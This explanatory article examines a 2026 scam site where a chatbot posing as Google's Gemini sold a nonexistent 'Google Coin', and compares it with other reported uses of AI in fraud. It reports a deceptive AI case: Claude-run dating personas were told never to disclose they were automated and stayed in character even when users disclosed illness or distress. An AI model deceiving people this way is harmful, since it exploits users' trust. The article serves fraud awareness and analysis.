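# The fake Gemini chatbot that sold "Google Coin"

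## Cryptocurrency presales, fake brand coins and chatbots

In February 2026 the security company Malwarebytes found a live website using Google's logo to sell "Google Coin", a cryptocurrency that does not exist. A chatbot on the site, presented as Google's AI assistant Gemini, answered visitors' questions about the investment, quoted future prices and steered them towards paying in cryptocurrency. The company's report, *Scammers use fake “Gemini” AI chatbot to sell fake “Google Coin”* (2026), appeared on 18 February and drew attention because of the chatbot. Fake coins already existed, but until then a person had usually had to persuade the victims, often over a messaging app such as Telegram, and could talk to only so many at once. Malwarebytes argued that chatbots "remove that bottleneck entirely", though a single website is not enough evidence to settle such a general claim about fraud.

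### Tokens, addresses and payments

A cryptocurrency is digital money that exists as entries in a shared record called a blockchain. Many separate computers keep copies of this record and add new transactions under common rules. Bitcoin and Ether are the best-known cryptocurrencies. A token is a unit of value that a blockchain records. Anyone can create a token without permission, with any name and in any quantity, according to *Token pre-sale scams*, a help page from MetaMask, which makes a popular wallet program. A token with "Google" in its name is therefore no evidence that Google was involved.

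People hold cryptocurrency in a wallet, which may be a program, an online account or a small device. Each wallet has an address, a long string of letters and numbers, to which others can send funds. The FTC's *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, a guide from the US consumer protection agency, explains that the blockchain usually shows everyone the amount of a transaction and the addresses on both sides. It does not show the owners' names, although investigators can sometimes work them out. Anyone who knows a scammer's address can therefore add up what it has received without knowing who paid or who collected. Malwarebytes listed six such addresses at the end of its report.

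To make a cryptocurrency payment, the owner of a wallet signs an instruction with a secret key, and the network checks the signature and records the transfer. After that, only the holder of the receiving address can send the money back. A card payment goes through banks and a card company, so the buyer can dispute the charge, and the card company has a process for getting the money back. Someone who pays a scammer in cryptocurrency has no such process, and the FTC says they will usually get the money back only if the recipient returns it.

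Many people pay from an account at an exchange, a company that buys, sells and stores cryptocurrency for its customers. The exchange can sometimes block a payment to a scam before the money leaves. Arntz (2026), in *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto*, reported that the exchange Coinbase says it blocked $4.7 million in attempted payments to one scam this way.

### How a genuine presale works

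A presale is the sale of a token before anyone can trade it. The price is usually below what the seller says will be the listing price, the price at which the token starts trading on an exchange. Projects use presales to raise money, and buyers take part because buying a successful token early can be very profitable.

Coinbase began hosting such sales in November 2025, and its rules illustrate how an orderly sale works. A buyer reads disclosures about the token, sets aside funds in USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, and requests an amount. Coinbase then allots the tokens and returns any unused money, according to Coinbase's *Get early access to upcoming tokens*. An algorithm sets each buyer's share to keep large buyers from getting most of the supply. The project behind the token cannot sell its own holdings for six months, as Bloomberg's *Coinbase to Offer New Crypto Tokens to Traders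 Ahead of Listing* (2025) reported.

The first token sold on the platform came from Monad, a new blockchain. Monad offered 7.5 billion tokens at $0.025 each, which would raise $187.5 million. The sale was oversubscribed, with about 85,800 people committing $269 million. Buyers had to pass Coinbase's identity checks, and people in some regions could not take part. Trading opened on 24 November at close to the sale price. The Defiant's *Monad Launches Mainnet, MON Trades Near ICO Price* reported a price of about $0.0254, after a brief high of $0.0286. Within a week the token had nearly doubled from its sale price and then lost all of that gain. It fell as low as $0.0225, a tenth below the sale price, before recovering slightly, according to The Defiant's *Monad Briefly Dips Below ICO Price*.

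Monad's sellers could set the presale price, but the market set the price once trading began. A seller who names a listing price in advance is making a forecast at best. The chatbot on the Google Coin site quoted a listing price about seven times the presale price.

Genuine sellers also have to identify themselves where the law covers them. The EU's regulation on crypto-assets requires a "white paper" for a public token offer. Springlex's *Article 6 Content and form of the crypto-asset white paper* (2023), a reprint of the legal text, lists what it must contain, including information about the project and about whoever offers and issues the token. Private buyers who purchase directly from the seller also have 14 days to withdraw, according to *Article 13 Right of withdrawal* on the website of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, though this right is of little use if nobody can find the seller.

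The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed its own rules for crypto offerings on 18 August 2026, half a year after the Google Coin report. According to Orrick's *SEC proposes tailored securities offering framework for digital asset investment contracts* (2026), one route would let a project raise up to $5 million over four years and would require public filings, while another would allow up to $75 million in each 12-month period. Skadden's *SEC’s Regulation Crypto Assets Is a Major Step Toward Clarity* (2026) adds that anyone could buy under the smaller route. Under the larger one, investors who do not meet the SEC's wealth or income tests could invest no more than 10% of their annual income or net worth, whichever is greater.

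Public presales were returning to ordinary finance when the Google Coin site was running. Coinbase advertises its sales as the first since 2018 to be widely available to all its US customers, and the Monad sale took place three months before Malwarebytes published its report. Someone who had heard of the Monad sale would have had less reason to find a presale odd in itself.

### Why a fake presale needs no token

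Buyers in a presale pay now and receive tokens later, so a fraudster can take their money without ever creating a token. A web page can show a price, a "Buy" button and a growing balance, all of which are just text and numbers that its owner controls. The payment goes to a wallet address. Buyers don't expect to trade before the listing date, so they may not suspect that the token is missing until long after they have paid. Malwarebytes found no exchange listing and no token of real value behind the purchase on the Google Coin site.

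MetaMask warns that even an unambitious scammer can now quickly make a fairly sleek page like this, so a professional look isn't evidence that a page is legitimate. Some groups produce such pages in bulk. DomainTools' *Idolized Crypto Scams* traced roughly 250 web domains, including some for fake presales, to a single operation.

A bare web page lacks credibility, so scammers commonly pose as a known company or product to exploit people's trust in it. The FTC describes a version that fits this case closely, in which scammers announce that an established business is launching its own cryptocurrency and support the story with social media advertisements, news articles or a slick website. MetaMask gives the example of an Amazon token, which scammers have promoted repeatedly. Scammers had also used Google's name before, and Malwarebytes thought that these earlier fakes might even help a new one,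 since a person who looks up "Google Coin" will find that the name is already in circulation. The FTC suggests a better check, which is whether established news media have reported the launch, as they almost certainly would for a currency from Google.

Victims can lose money in two ways. In the simpler one, the victim sends a payment to the scammer's address, believing that it buys tokens, and loses the amount sent. The other uses a wallet drainer, a site that gets a visitor to connect a wallet and approve a transaction that empties it. A connected site can ask for a "token approval", which lets it move tokens of a certain type out of the wallet, up to a cap. Legitimate services use approvals too, so the request looks routine. A visitor who approves a high cap without understanding it may think they are making a small purchase when they are handing over everything they hold of that token.

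The Google Coin site took payment in Bitcoin, asking visitors who clicked "Buy" to send it to a specific address. Neither Malwarebytes nor Fox News, which covered the case later, mentions a wallet drainer. Blockchain.News' *Google Gemini Impersonators Push 'Google Coin' Scam* (2026) describes "wallet-draining contracts" and the theft of seed phrases, the lists of words that give full control of a wallet. It attributes these details to Fox News, but they are not in Fox's story, and there is no good reason to accept them.

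### Gemini and the name on a chat window

Gemini is both Google's AI assistant and the family of AI models it runs on. People use the assistant through Google's websites and apps. Google also sells access to the models, so other companies can build them into products under any name they choose.

The owner of a website chooses the name, icon and green "Online" dot on its chat window, and no technical check ties any of these to the program that writes the replies. As Malwarebytes wrote, "Anyone can name a chatbot anything." The name and sparkle icon on the Google Coin site therefore show which brand the scammers wanted to imitate, but not what software they used. Malwarebytes did not identify the software, which could have been a competitor's model, a much simpler program or even a Gemini model under instructions from the scammers.

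Scammers can also use the real Gemini instead of posing as it. *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on a group called Outsider Enterprise, which reportedly used its Telegram channels to teach others how to build imitation websites with Gemini. The group offered nearly 300 templates for copying the sites of Google, YouTube, government agencies and others. Victims of those sites had no reason to know that AI was involved, whereas the Google Coin scammers wanted visitors to notice their AI assistant.

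Three terms help to describe what may run behind such a window.

A scripted bot is a chat program that picks its replies from prewritten text. It matches the visitor's message to a prepared answer, for instance by looking for keywords such as "price" or "refund". When nothing matches, it gives a stock reply or passes the visitor to a human.

A language model is an AI system trained on a large amount of text. It writes a new reply to each message by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the conversation so far. It can therefore respond to questions that nobody foresaw, and it may word the same answer differently for different visitors.

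A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator gives a language model and that users normally do not see. The model receives these instructions along with the conversation, so they affect every reply. A shoe shop might use them to keep its assistant talking about shoes, and a scammer can just as easily use them to give a model a false name, a list of selling points and a ban on certain topics.

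### From the February report to the March headlines

Malwarebytes published the story on 18 February 2026, although many later accounts place the discovery in March. The security news site Dark Reading covered it the same day; a summary of its article, *Scam abuses Gemini chatbots to convince people to buy fake crypto*, is time-stamped 21:47 UTC. ConsumerAffairs' *If a bot tries to sell you a new ‘Google Coin’* followed on 19 February. Jungco (2026) covered it for the trade site TechRepublic in *Scammers Use Fake Gemini AI Chatbot for Crypto Scam* on 20 February, and by then heise's *Scam* had covered it for the German technology press.

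Fox News brought the case to a much wider public almost three weeks after the original report. Blockchain.News gives the date of the Fox story as 9 March 2026 in an item dated the same day, and the technology company Better World Technology also cited the story that day. Fox wrote that Malwarebytes had "recently uncovered" the site but did not say when. Readers who first learned of the case from Fox would naturally have placed it in March, which is probably how the later date arose.

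The evidence of what the chatbot did comes from one set of observations that Malwarebytes made on one website, and other coverage adds very little. ConsumerAffairs, heise, Jungco and Fox all repeat Malwarebytes' account of an exchange in which a visitor asks about buying 100 coins, and none reports a test of its own. Fox asked Google for comment but had no reply by its deadline. Better World Technology wrote that Google "has confirmed" that it has no cryptocurrency, but in the original report that statement comes from Malwarebytes, not Google.

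## What Malwarebytes found on the Google Coin site

Stefan Dasic, who has a background in testing malware and antivirus software, wrote the Google Coin report for Malwarebytes. He examined one live site and described its pages, chatbot and payment step, with screenshots. A close description of one site can establish that this kind of scam happened, but not how often it happens or how well it works.

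### The presale page

The site had a clean design in Google's style, with the "G" logo, navigation menus and a dashboard that tracked the presale. The logo probably mattered most, because buyers first want to know who is behind an unknown token, and the logo made it look as though Google was.

The scammers displayed six more logos under the heading "Trusted By Industry": OpenAI, Google, Binance, Squarespace, Coinbase and SpaceX. None of these companies had any connection to the project, according to Malwarebytes. The heading is hard to check because it does not say what any of the companies did. Binance and Coinbase are large exchanges, so displaying their logos also hints that someone will trade the token once the presale ends. Google's inclusion is odd, because Google would hardly appear among the outside companies that trust the coin if it were Google's own product.

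The dashboard carried three more claims: the presale was in "Stage 5 of 5", buyers had already taken more than 9.9 million tokens, and the token would be listed on 18 February. Malwarebytes calls this manufactured urgency, though each claim would affect a hesitant visitor differently. A fifth stage out of five implies that four earlier rounds sold out and that no other will follow, so anyone who waits will have to pay the much higher listing price. The sales figure suggests that a great many people have already decided to buy. The listing date limits the time for thinking and makes the promised profit seem close.

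The scammers could set the sales counter to any number they liked. At the advertised price of $3.95, the 9.9 million tokens it showed as sold would have brought in about $39 million, or less if earlier stages were cheaper, as they often are in staged presales. If everyone had bought 100 tokens, there would have been 99,000 buyers. These numbers look believable beside the genuine Monad sale, which drew a similar number of people and sought far more money. They suggest many buyers without seeming absurd for a company of Google's size.

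Malwarebytes published its report at 10:10 UTC on 18 February, the same day as the listing date, so Dasic must have looked at the site before the deadline passed. He does not say when he looked. A fixed date is a problem for a fraudster because buyers will expect to trade once it arrives. The operators could have quickly changed the date or abandoned the site, but none of the later coverage describes what visitors saw on 19 February.

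### What the chatbot told visitors

The chatbot introduced itself as "Gemini — your AI assistant for the Google Coin platform." Malwarebytes reports that when asked "Will I get rich if I buy 100 coins?", it replied that $395 of coins at the current price of $3.95 each would be worth $2,755 at the listing price of $27.55, which it described as "approximately 7x" growth. It also invited the visitor to ask "how to participate".

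The multiplication is correct, which helps make the answer persuasive. A visitor can confirm on a calculator that 100 times $27.55 is $2,755, but this doesn't show whether anyone will ever pay $27.55 for the token. The only personal detail in the reply was the visitor's own number of coins. The reply's last line then moved from whether to buy to how to buy.

Dasic also recorded how the chatbot responded to skeptical questions. It consistently described itself as "the official helper for the Google Coin platform", but would not name a registered company, regulator, licence number, audit firm or official email address. It answered concerns with general talk of "transparency" and "security", and never accepted that the project could be a scam. It referred harder questions to an unnamed "manager".

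The refusal to name a company is the most informative of these five behaviours. A genuine seller covered by the EU's rules has to publish who is offering and issuing the token, so this information should already be public. Refusing is also safer for a scammer than inventing a company or licence number, because anyone could check an official register and find it missing.

According to Malwarebytes, the chatbot, when pressed, returned to the same few selling points: a roadmap for 2026, "military-grade encryption", the use of AI and a rising number of investors. None of these shows who runs the project. Even if the encryption claim is true, it is irrelevant, because encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering data but doesn't protect someone who willingly sends money to a thief.

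The "manager" suggests that the chatbot had not fully replaced human scammers. Dasic headed one part of his report "AI as the closer", after the salesperson who gets a customer to commit, but he thought the manager was "likely a human closer waiting in the wings". heise reasonably concluded that the scam probably did not run entirely without people. If so, the chatbot handled the routine conversations and left the most sceptical visitors to staff. This would let a small group deal with many more people than before, but it would not support Malwarebytes' claim that the need for human labour was removed "entirely". There may also have been no manager. Dasic does not describe speaking to one, and the chatbot could offer a manager to end an awkward line of questions whether or not one existed.

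His broader finding, that the persona "never breaks", is hard to assess because he doesn't say how many questions he asked, over how many sessions, or whether he tried any of the usual tricks for getting a chatbot to abandon its instructions. The finding shows that the chatbot stayed in character during his own tests, but it doesn't settle whether the program was a language model.

### Prices and bonuses

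The promised growth from $3.95 to $27.55 is a factor of 6.97. Monad's token, by comparison, did not quite double at its first-week peak.

The scammers also offered a bonus that rose with the size of the purchase, from 5% at 100 tokens to 30% at 100,000. Malwarebytes gives only the lowest and highest rates and does not say what form the bonus took. ConsumerAffairs interpreted it as extra tokens, which is the natural reading, and the table below uses that interpretation.

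| Tokens bought | Cost | Bonus | Promised value at listing | Promised factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.95 | none | $27.55 | 6.97 |
| 99 | $391.05 | none | $2,727.45 | 6.97 |
| 100 | $395 | 5 tokens | $2,892.75 | 7.32 |
| 100,000 | $395,000 | 30,000 tokens | $3,581,500 | 9.07 |

The effect is strongest at the threshold. A visitor about to buy 99 tokens could pay another $3.95 and receive six more, supposedly worth $165.30 at listing. Anyone who believed the prices would have a strong reason to reach 100, and buyers just short of a higher threshold would have an even stronger one.

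A visitor would have to send $395,000 to collect the full bonus. Few people can do so, and the scammers may not have expected anyone to, but a very large top tier can still help them by making a payment of a few thousand dollars look cautious. The promised return per dollar also rose with the amount sent, from about seven times to about nine, which gave buyers a reason to put more money into a single risky asset when a larger stake should have made them more careful.

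heise read the bonus as a discount instead. On that reading 100,000 tokens would cost $276,500 and be worth $2,755,000 at listing, a factor of almost 10. The difference is of little practical importance, since the tokens did not exist, but it shows how much the retellings had to fill in.

The chatbot quoted $2,755 for a purchase of 100 coins, leaving out the 5% bonus that the purchase qualified for. With the bonus, it could have promised $2,892.75. A good human salesperson would probably have mentioned the extra coins. Perhaps whoever set up the chatbot left the bonus out of its instructions, or meant it to come up later in the conversation. Dasic does not comment on the discrepancy.

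### From the "Buy" button to the payment

Clicking "Buy" opened a wallet dashboard that looked like an ordinary cryptocurrency platform. It showed balances for Bitcoin, Ethereum and "Google", a token that supposedly ran on a blockchain called "Google-Chain".

There is no such blockchain, and inventing one helped the scammers. If they had claimed their token was on Ethereum, a suspicious visitor could have looked for it with a block explorer, a website that displays a blockchain's public records. These show whether a token exists, how many units there are and which addresses hold them. An imaginary blockchain has no records, so buyers could see their "Google" balance only on the scammers' own page. That page also showed the balance next to two well-known currencies, which made it look like another of the same kind.

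By showing balances, the dashboard would also have made visitors feel that they already had an account. Sending Bitcoin would then have felt like topping it up, although the money was going to a stranger.

Visitors could choose any number of tokens, and the site asked for the matching payment in Bitcoin to a particular address. It stated no minimum, so someone with doubts could try it with a few dollars. Malwarebytes' account of the purchase ends at this step, with a screenshot captioned "Waiting for payment". Dasic does not report sending any money, so it isn't known whether the "Google" balance rose after a payment, whether the site then asked for more, or whether a person got in touch.

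The design suited people who already owned Bitcoin, since they could have gone from the chat to an irreversible payment in minutes. Anyone else would first have had to open an account at an exchange and buy some, which takes time and gives the exchange a chance to step in. The scammers may have had instructions ready for beginners, though.

### Six addresses and no total

Malwarebytes mentions payment only in Bitcoin, but only one of the six wallet addresses in its report has the format of a Bitcoin address. The other five have the formats used on Ethereum, Solana, Dogecoin, Tron and the XRP Ledger, which are separate blockchains with their own currencies. Most likely, the site could also take payment in other currencies, but Dasic does not say where he found each address.

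Nobody appears to have published how much the six addresses received in total, although anyone could calculate it from the public records. The total would be a poor measure of what victims lost, as a case from the same month shows.

DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), which describes the operation with roughly 250 domains, examined the two busiest Bitcoin wallets that investigators had found on fake giveaway sites. Together the wallets had received about 1.5 Bitcoin, all from a single address that the investigators linked to the operator and none from victims. The investigators suspected that the operator was sending money in circles to make the scheme look busy and trustworthy to anyone who looked up the wallets.

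The same investigators found only two payments that they attributed to real victims. Both went to a fake presale site, and together they were worth about $300. The investigators recognised the first because it was exactly 0.0985 Ether. The site's code multiplied whatever the visitor entered by 0.985 before sending it, so an entry of 0.1 would produce that amount. DomainTools also warned that the operator might collect money at addresses other than the ones shown, so the true losses could be much larger.

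A total for the Google Coin addresses would be too high if the operators had moved their own money through the wallets or used the same addresses for other scams, and too low if the site gave some visitors different addresses. To get a useful figure, someone would have to trace where each payment came from.

### What the report leaves out

Security companies often end a report with "indicators of compromise" (IOCs), technical details that help others recognise the same attack. Malwarebytes lists addresses under "IOCs" but omits the site's domain. With the domain, other researchers could find out when it was registered and which company hosted it, look for archived copies, and search for other sites built from the same code. DomainTools began its own investigation with 60 suspect domains that shared one tag from Google Analytics, a service for counting visitors.

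Dasic doesn't say how people reached the site either, whether through an advertisement, a search result, a social media post or a private message. The route matters for judging the chatbot, because a visitor sent by a trusted friend or a fake celebrity video may have been ready to pay before the chat began. He also doesn't estimate how many people visited, and a screenshot of the site can't show that.

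The report includes no complaint, interview or traced payment from a victim. Its introduction states that the sales pitch "ultimately ended with victims sending an irreversible crypto payment", but this probably describes where the pitch was meant to lead. The report also calls the chatbot "very convincing", which is the judgement of a professional who knew he was looking at a fraud. Potential investors could have found it more or less convincing. Without any record of payments, there is no way to tell whether the chatbot persuaded anyone who would otherwise have left.

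The operators are also unknown. Dasic does not name a person, group or country, or link the site to any other site. The software behind the chatbot has not been identified either. Google might have been able to find out whether it was one of its own models, but the company did not answer Fox News before the deadline.

Malwarebytes has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells scam protection. The report recommends two of its products: Browser Guard, a free tool that blocks scam sites, and Scam Guard, which checks suspicious screenshots or links that users submit. The company benefits if readers believe that this kind of fraud is new, convincing and about to spread. Its general claims therefore need more evidence, such as the prediction that chatbots on scam sites "will become more common" or the suggestion that the chatbot may be the scammers' most effective tool. The commercial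 interest is no reason to doubt the prices, the banner or the quoted replies, which are specific and come with screenshots. Malwarebytes supports its claim of a wider trend with a figure of roughly 60% from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, but that figure covers AI tools of every kind.

### How retellings went beyond the report

Many later accounts supplied what Malwarebytes had left out, usually without giving any source for it.

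Later coverage claimed victims that the Malwarebytes report had not identified. In *Scammers Are Using Gemini AI Chatbots to Push Fake Crypto*, on the technology site Gadget Review, de Boer added "Victims Are Falling for It" to the headline and called the results "terrifyingly effective". The article names no victim and reports no losses from the site. Malwarebytes thought a chatbot could handle "hundreds of visitors" at once, which the article changes to "hundreds of victims". Yahoo Finance carried the same headline, according to the source list in Better World Technology's *AI-Powered 'Google Coin' Scam Uses Fake Gemini Chatbot to Defraud Investors*, so the claim probably reached many people who never saw the original report.

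Aviatrix, a cloud security company, cited Malwarebytes and wrote that the payments had resulted in "significant financial losses", but listed the estimated loss as "N/A" further down the same page. The page also labels the case with standard attack techniques, including targeted emails with harmful attachments. Such emails would explain how visitors reached the site, but Malwarebytes doesn't mention any. Blockchain.News wrote that visitors came through sponsored links and credited this to Fox News, whose story doesn't say this.

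Accounts of the human role differ even more. In the original Malwarebytes report, the chatbot referred visitors who asked tougher questions to a manager. Apostol (2026), in *Malicious Gemini AI Chatbot Sells Fake Google Coin in Scam Campaign*, left out the manager and wrote that the chatbot overcame scepticism "without human intervention". ConsumerAffairs and TechRepublic included a human but described a different role. According to ConsumerAffairs, such an operation could pass on "only the most promising leads", and Jungco suggested in TechRepublic that a person might step in "to close larger payments". Both describe a scammer who takes over the most eager customers, but the Malwarebytes report supports only the description of one who reassures the most doubtful.

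Some of the details added in other coverage may be accurate. Apostol wrote that victims paid in Bitcoin or Ethereum. Malwarebytes describes only Bitcoin payments, but its list includes an Ethereum-style address, so Apostol could be right. Fox News mentioned countdowns on the site, and Jungco included countdown timers among the pressure tactics in a passage on Malwarebytes' advice. The report's text mentions a listing date and a final stage but no timer, though either outlet could have seen one in the screenshots.

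The headlines made it unclear whose chatbot it was. Dark Reading's headline referred to a scam that "abuses Gemini chatbots", and de Boer wrote of scammers "using Gemini AI chatbots". Both phrases suggest that criminals had taken over Google's product or were running their scam on it. Malwarebytes had established only that the chatbot carried Gemini's name and a similar icon.

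## What kind of program the chatbot may have been

Malwarebytes calls the Google Coin chatbot AI throughout its report, but also says it returned to "the same scripted claims" and was "running a script" when it quoted a future price. These descriptions are consistent if "script" means a sales pitch, which a language model can follow as a salesperson would, but not if it means prewritten replies. Dasic reports what the chatbot wrote but no technical test of the software, so the replies are almost the only evidence of what kind of program it was.

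How new this scam was depends partly on the kind of program it used. A scripted bot, like a language model, can talk to hundreds of visitors at once, and ordinary companies had such bots on their websites long before 2026. Scammers could therefore have used one years earlier to remove much of the bottleneck that Malwarebytes describes, at least for simple questions. A language model could also handle questions that the operators had not foreseen, which hesitant investors may well ask.

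### Three designs that fit the case

A scripted bot, which matches keywords to prewritten answers, can still seem to calculate because its answers can contain blanks for numbers. For example, it can find the number 100 next to the word "coins", multiply it by two stored prices, and insert the results into a prewritten sentence. Such a bot should use the same wording each time it gives the same answer, and it may respond to an unforeseen question with the answer to a different one.

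If the chatbot was a language model, it wrote each reply afresh. The operators would have had to put the coin's prices and selling points into its system prompt, because no model could know the details of a coin they had invented. Such a chatbot should use what the visitor wrote several messages earlier, and its wording should vary unless the operators reduce the variation. It may also make things up, such as a licence number when a visitor presses for one, unless its instructions rule that out.

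Either program can also pass difficult questions or promising buyers to a staff member. The visitor might then notice a wait, a change of style, typing errors or replies only at certain hours. These signs would be harder to notice if the staff member was choosing from replies suggested by a language model.

### What the recorded replies can settle

A scripted bot could have produced the seemingly tailored answer about 100 coins by filling in a template, since the answer required only one number from the visitor and two multiplications. The operators might even have stored the whole answer, because 100 coins was the smallest purchase that earned a bonus and therefore an obvious example to prepare. "Will I get rich" is an unusual way to ask about a price. A language model would have understood it easily, but a scripted bot could have found the right reply from "buy" and "100 coins" alone.

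The repeated phrases could have come from either a scripted bot or a language model. A scripted bot has to repeat itself once it has used its few stored answers. A language model with a short list of selling points would also keep returning to them, because it would have no other facts about the coin. The language model would be more likely to reword those points each time, but Malwarebytes quotes only fragments of a few words each, such as "growing community of investors", which are too short to show whether the chatbot did this.

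A user who finds the right words can sometimes get a language model to drop its persona, but a scripted bot has no text outside its role. The chatbot's steady persona is therefore evidence that it was scripted, but only slight evidence, because language models can also stay in a false role for a long time. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes dating-app personas that ran on Claude and stayed in character in effectively every exchange the company sampled.

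Malwarebytes also wrote that the chatbot "doesn't get confused" when pressed. This is the best evidence that it used a language model, because simple scripted bots often do get confused. But Dasic's recorded questions about the company, its regulator and its auditor are ones any suspicious investor might ask, so a careful scammer could have prepared answers. Vague talk of "transparency" can also serve as a passable reply to almost any doubt.

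The chatbot's offer to refer visitors to a "manager" is consistent with any design. Scripted bots commonly refer visitors to a colleague when they find no matching reply, and an operator can just as easily tell a language model to do the same. Even a visitor who accepted the offer might have reached a language model playing the manager.

The chatbot's greeting contained a long dash, which many readers now take as a sign of AI writing. This is weak evidence too, because a scammer can use a language model to write the stored answers for a scripted bot. A missing dash would not have ruled out AI either. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who told ChatGPT to remove such dashes from its output.

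A language model is still the more likely explanation, mostly for reasons outside the recorded replies. By February 2026, these models were cheap and easy to connect to a website. Dasic, who had talked to the chatbot at some length, took it for AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published the same month, describes a scam in which an AI chatbot made the first contact with victims. A well-prepared scripted bot remains possible.

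### Tests that would tell the programs apart

A few more questions to the live chatbot could have produced much stronger evidence.

| Test | Likely result from a scripted bot | Likely result from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question in several new sessions | The same text each time | The same points, usually in different words |
| Ask what a buyer of 140 coins has after selling half at the listing price | The value of all 140 coins, or a stock reply | 70 coins and $1,928.50 |
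| Refer to a remark from five messages earlier | A reply that ignores the remark | A reply that uses it |
| Switch to another language | A stock reply, or more English | A reply in that language |
| Ask for a rhyme about the coin | A stock reply | A rhyme, or a refusal that mentions the request |

A single result could mislead. Some scripted bots translate messages or store details about the visitor, and an operator can make a language model repeat itself almost exactly. The rhyme would be the strongest evidence against a scripted bot, because nobody is likely to have written one in advance. To detect a human, a tester could send long questions at different hours. A detailed reply within two seconds must come from software, but a slow reply proves little, since an operator can program a delay.

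The site's code could also have helped identify the kind of program. If the stored answers were part of the web page, anyone who saved the page could have read them. If the page sent each message to the operators' server, an outsider would have seen only the finished reply.

An AI company could check its own records for a system prompt that mentions the "Google Coin platform". A match would show that the chatbot used that company's model. If the company found nothing, the operators could still have used a competitor's model or run a model on their own computers.

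### Language models in conversations with victims

AI companies have reported several cases in which scammers used their models in conversations with victims. The largest is a network of dating apps that Anthropic described in September 2026. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to run the personas that talked to their users. The studio told users that the service was fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them and about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 messages a day. A person typing one message a minute for ten hours a day would send 600, so it would take about 280 people to match that volume.

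The personas resembled the Google Coin chatbot in several ways. Their system prompt told them never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed series of conversational stages. The studio's software tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Within a single conversation, the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, with no sign of the deception or the charges. In a few cases, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character.

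Even so, the studio needed people to make the video calls and follow users on social media, so it mixed gig workers into the same feed, about one for every three AI personas. The workers sent many of their text messages by tapping one of three replies that a smaller AI model proposed. Unlike a fake presale, the scam made its money when users ran out of messages and bought more with in-app coins. The case shows that a language model can keep up deceptive conversations with thousands of people, but not that one can persuade a stranger to make a large cryptocurrency payment.

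OpenAI's case from February 2026 is closer to the Google Coin design. OpenAI calls it "Date Bait" and thinks the scammers were very probably in Cambodia. They advertised a fake dating and escort service to young men in Indonesia, and the advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered a menu of women and relationships, then sent the visitor to Telegram. There, human operators continued the conversation using ChatGPT and some automated messages before a "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victim to pay for increasingly expensive "tasks".

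The scammers' reports to ChatGPT suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and scammers may exaggerate to their supervisors. The division of labour is better documented, because OpenAI could see staff using the model and supervisors tracking a "Reception Team". That division makes it more believable that the "manager" on the Google Coin site was a real person. However, the receptionist routinely passed visitors on, while the Google Coin chatbot mentioned its manager when the questions got harder, and the site could take a payment without a manager.

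OpenAI described this mixture of an automated chatbot and manual prompting as unusual. More often, the scammers in its reports talked to victims themselves and used ChatGPT as an assistant. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI primarily to work faster or on a larger scale, typically by translating and writing messages. Some scammers pasted in what a target had written and asked the model to continue as a fake investment expert. Another group had ChatGPT translate an entire WhatsApp group conversation from Chinese all at once, then posted the lines from about half a dozen accounts so that a newcomer would seem to have joined an active group of investors.

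In 2025, Anthropic found another service that left a human in the conversation, which it lists as a "Romance scam bot powered by AI models" (Anthropic, 2025). The bot ran on Telegram and wrote emotionally skilful messages for its users to send to their targets. According to the news article *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, it had more than 10,000 monthly users, but nobody knows how many victims they contacted.

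Scammers were still using human labour in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network that probably operated around Poipet in Cambodia and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages in romance, gambling, police-impersonation and investment scams, including some that involved cryptocurrency. The network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, but the total losses are unknown. It also used ChatGPT to create advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas, so it was still recruiting people to chat despite having access to a capable language model. Some of its staff may have been trafficked, and trapped workers cost little, which could weaken the incentive to replace them with software.

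Google's evidence is less direct. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from February, uses the term "rapport-building phishing" for attacks in which a model keeps up a believable conversation before the attacker sends malware. As examples, it describes two groups, working for the governments of Iran and North Korea, that used Gemini to research targets and prepare false identities. This is quite different from running a chatbot that talks to the public by itself. The cryptocurrency section of Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, from June 2026, covers fake token giveaways, fraudulent mining software and tutorials with code that empties wallets, but does not mention chatbots that talk to victims. Such an advisory covers only a few trends, so the omission is at most a weak sign that these chatbots were still uncommon. *Google sues Chinese scammers using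 Gemini AI for fraud* (Dent, 2026) reported that Google also sued a Chinese network in June 2026 over scams that used the real Gemini.

### "The Imitation Game"

AI companies see these conversations from the scammers' side. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, pose as a buyer on Telegram and talk to people selling sexual video chats, which criminals also use for blackmail. Their software searched for suspicious channels, followed links to others and picked out the accounts that seemed to be selling. It then asked them a general question about prices. If a seller answered, GPT-4 continued in short, casual messages and tried to get payment details. The researchers read every message before it was sent, which kept the sample small.

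The researchers examined 98 groups and channels, found 120 accounts and confirmed 53 as active sellers. Of these, 15 never replied, eight broke off the conversation and 30 gave at least one way to pay. The researchers treat the 30 as cases in which the seller did not notice a bot. This is generous, because a seller who did notice would lose nothing by sending payment details anyway. It is equally uncertain whether the eight who broke off had noticed, since none said so.

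The signs of automation on the seller's side come from a single conversation. Telegram labelled the account as a bot, and it opened with instructions to choose a service and a woman, pay, and then send a contact number. Later messages were more natural. Yao and colleagues suggest that either a person had taken over or the seller was using a language model, but they could not tell which. The label is firm evidence that the opening was automatic, but a scripted bot could easily have produced it.

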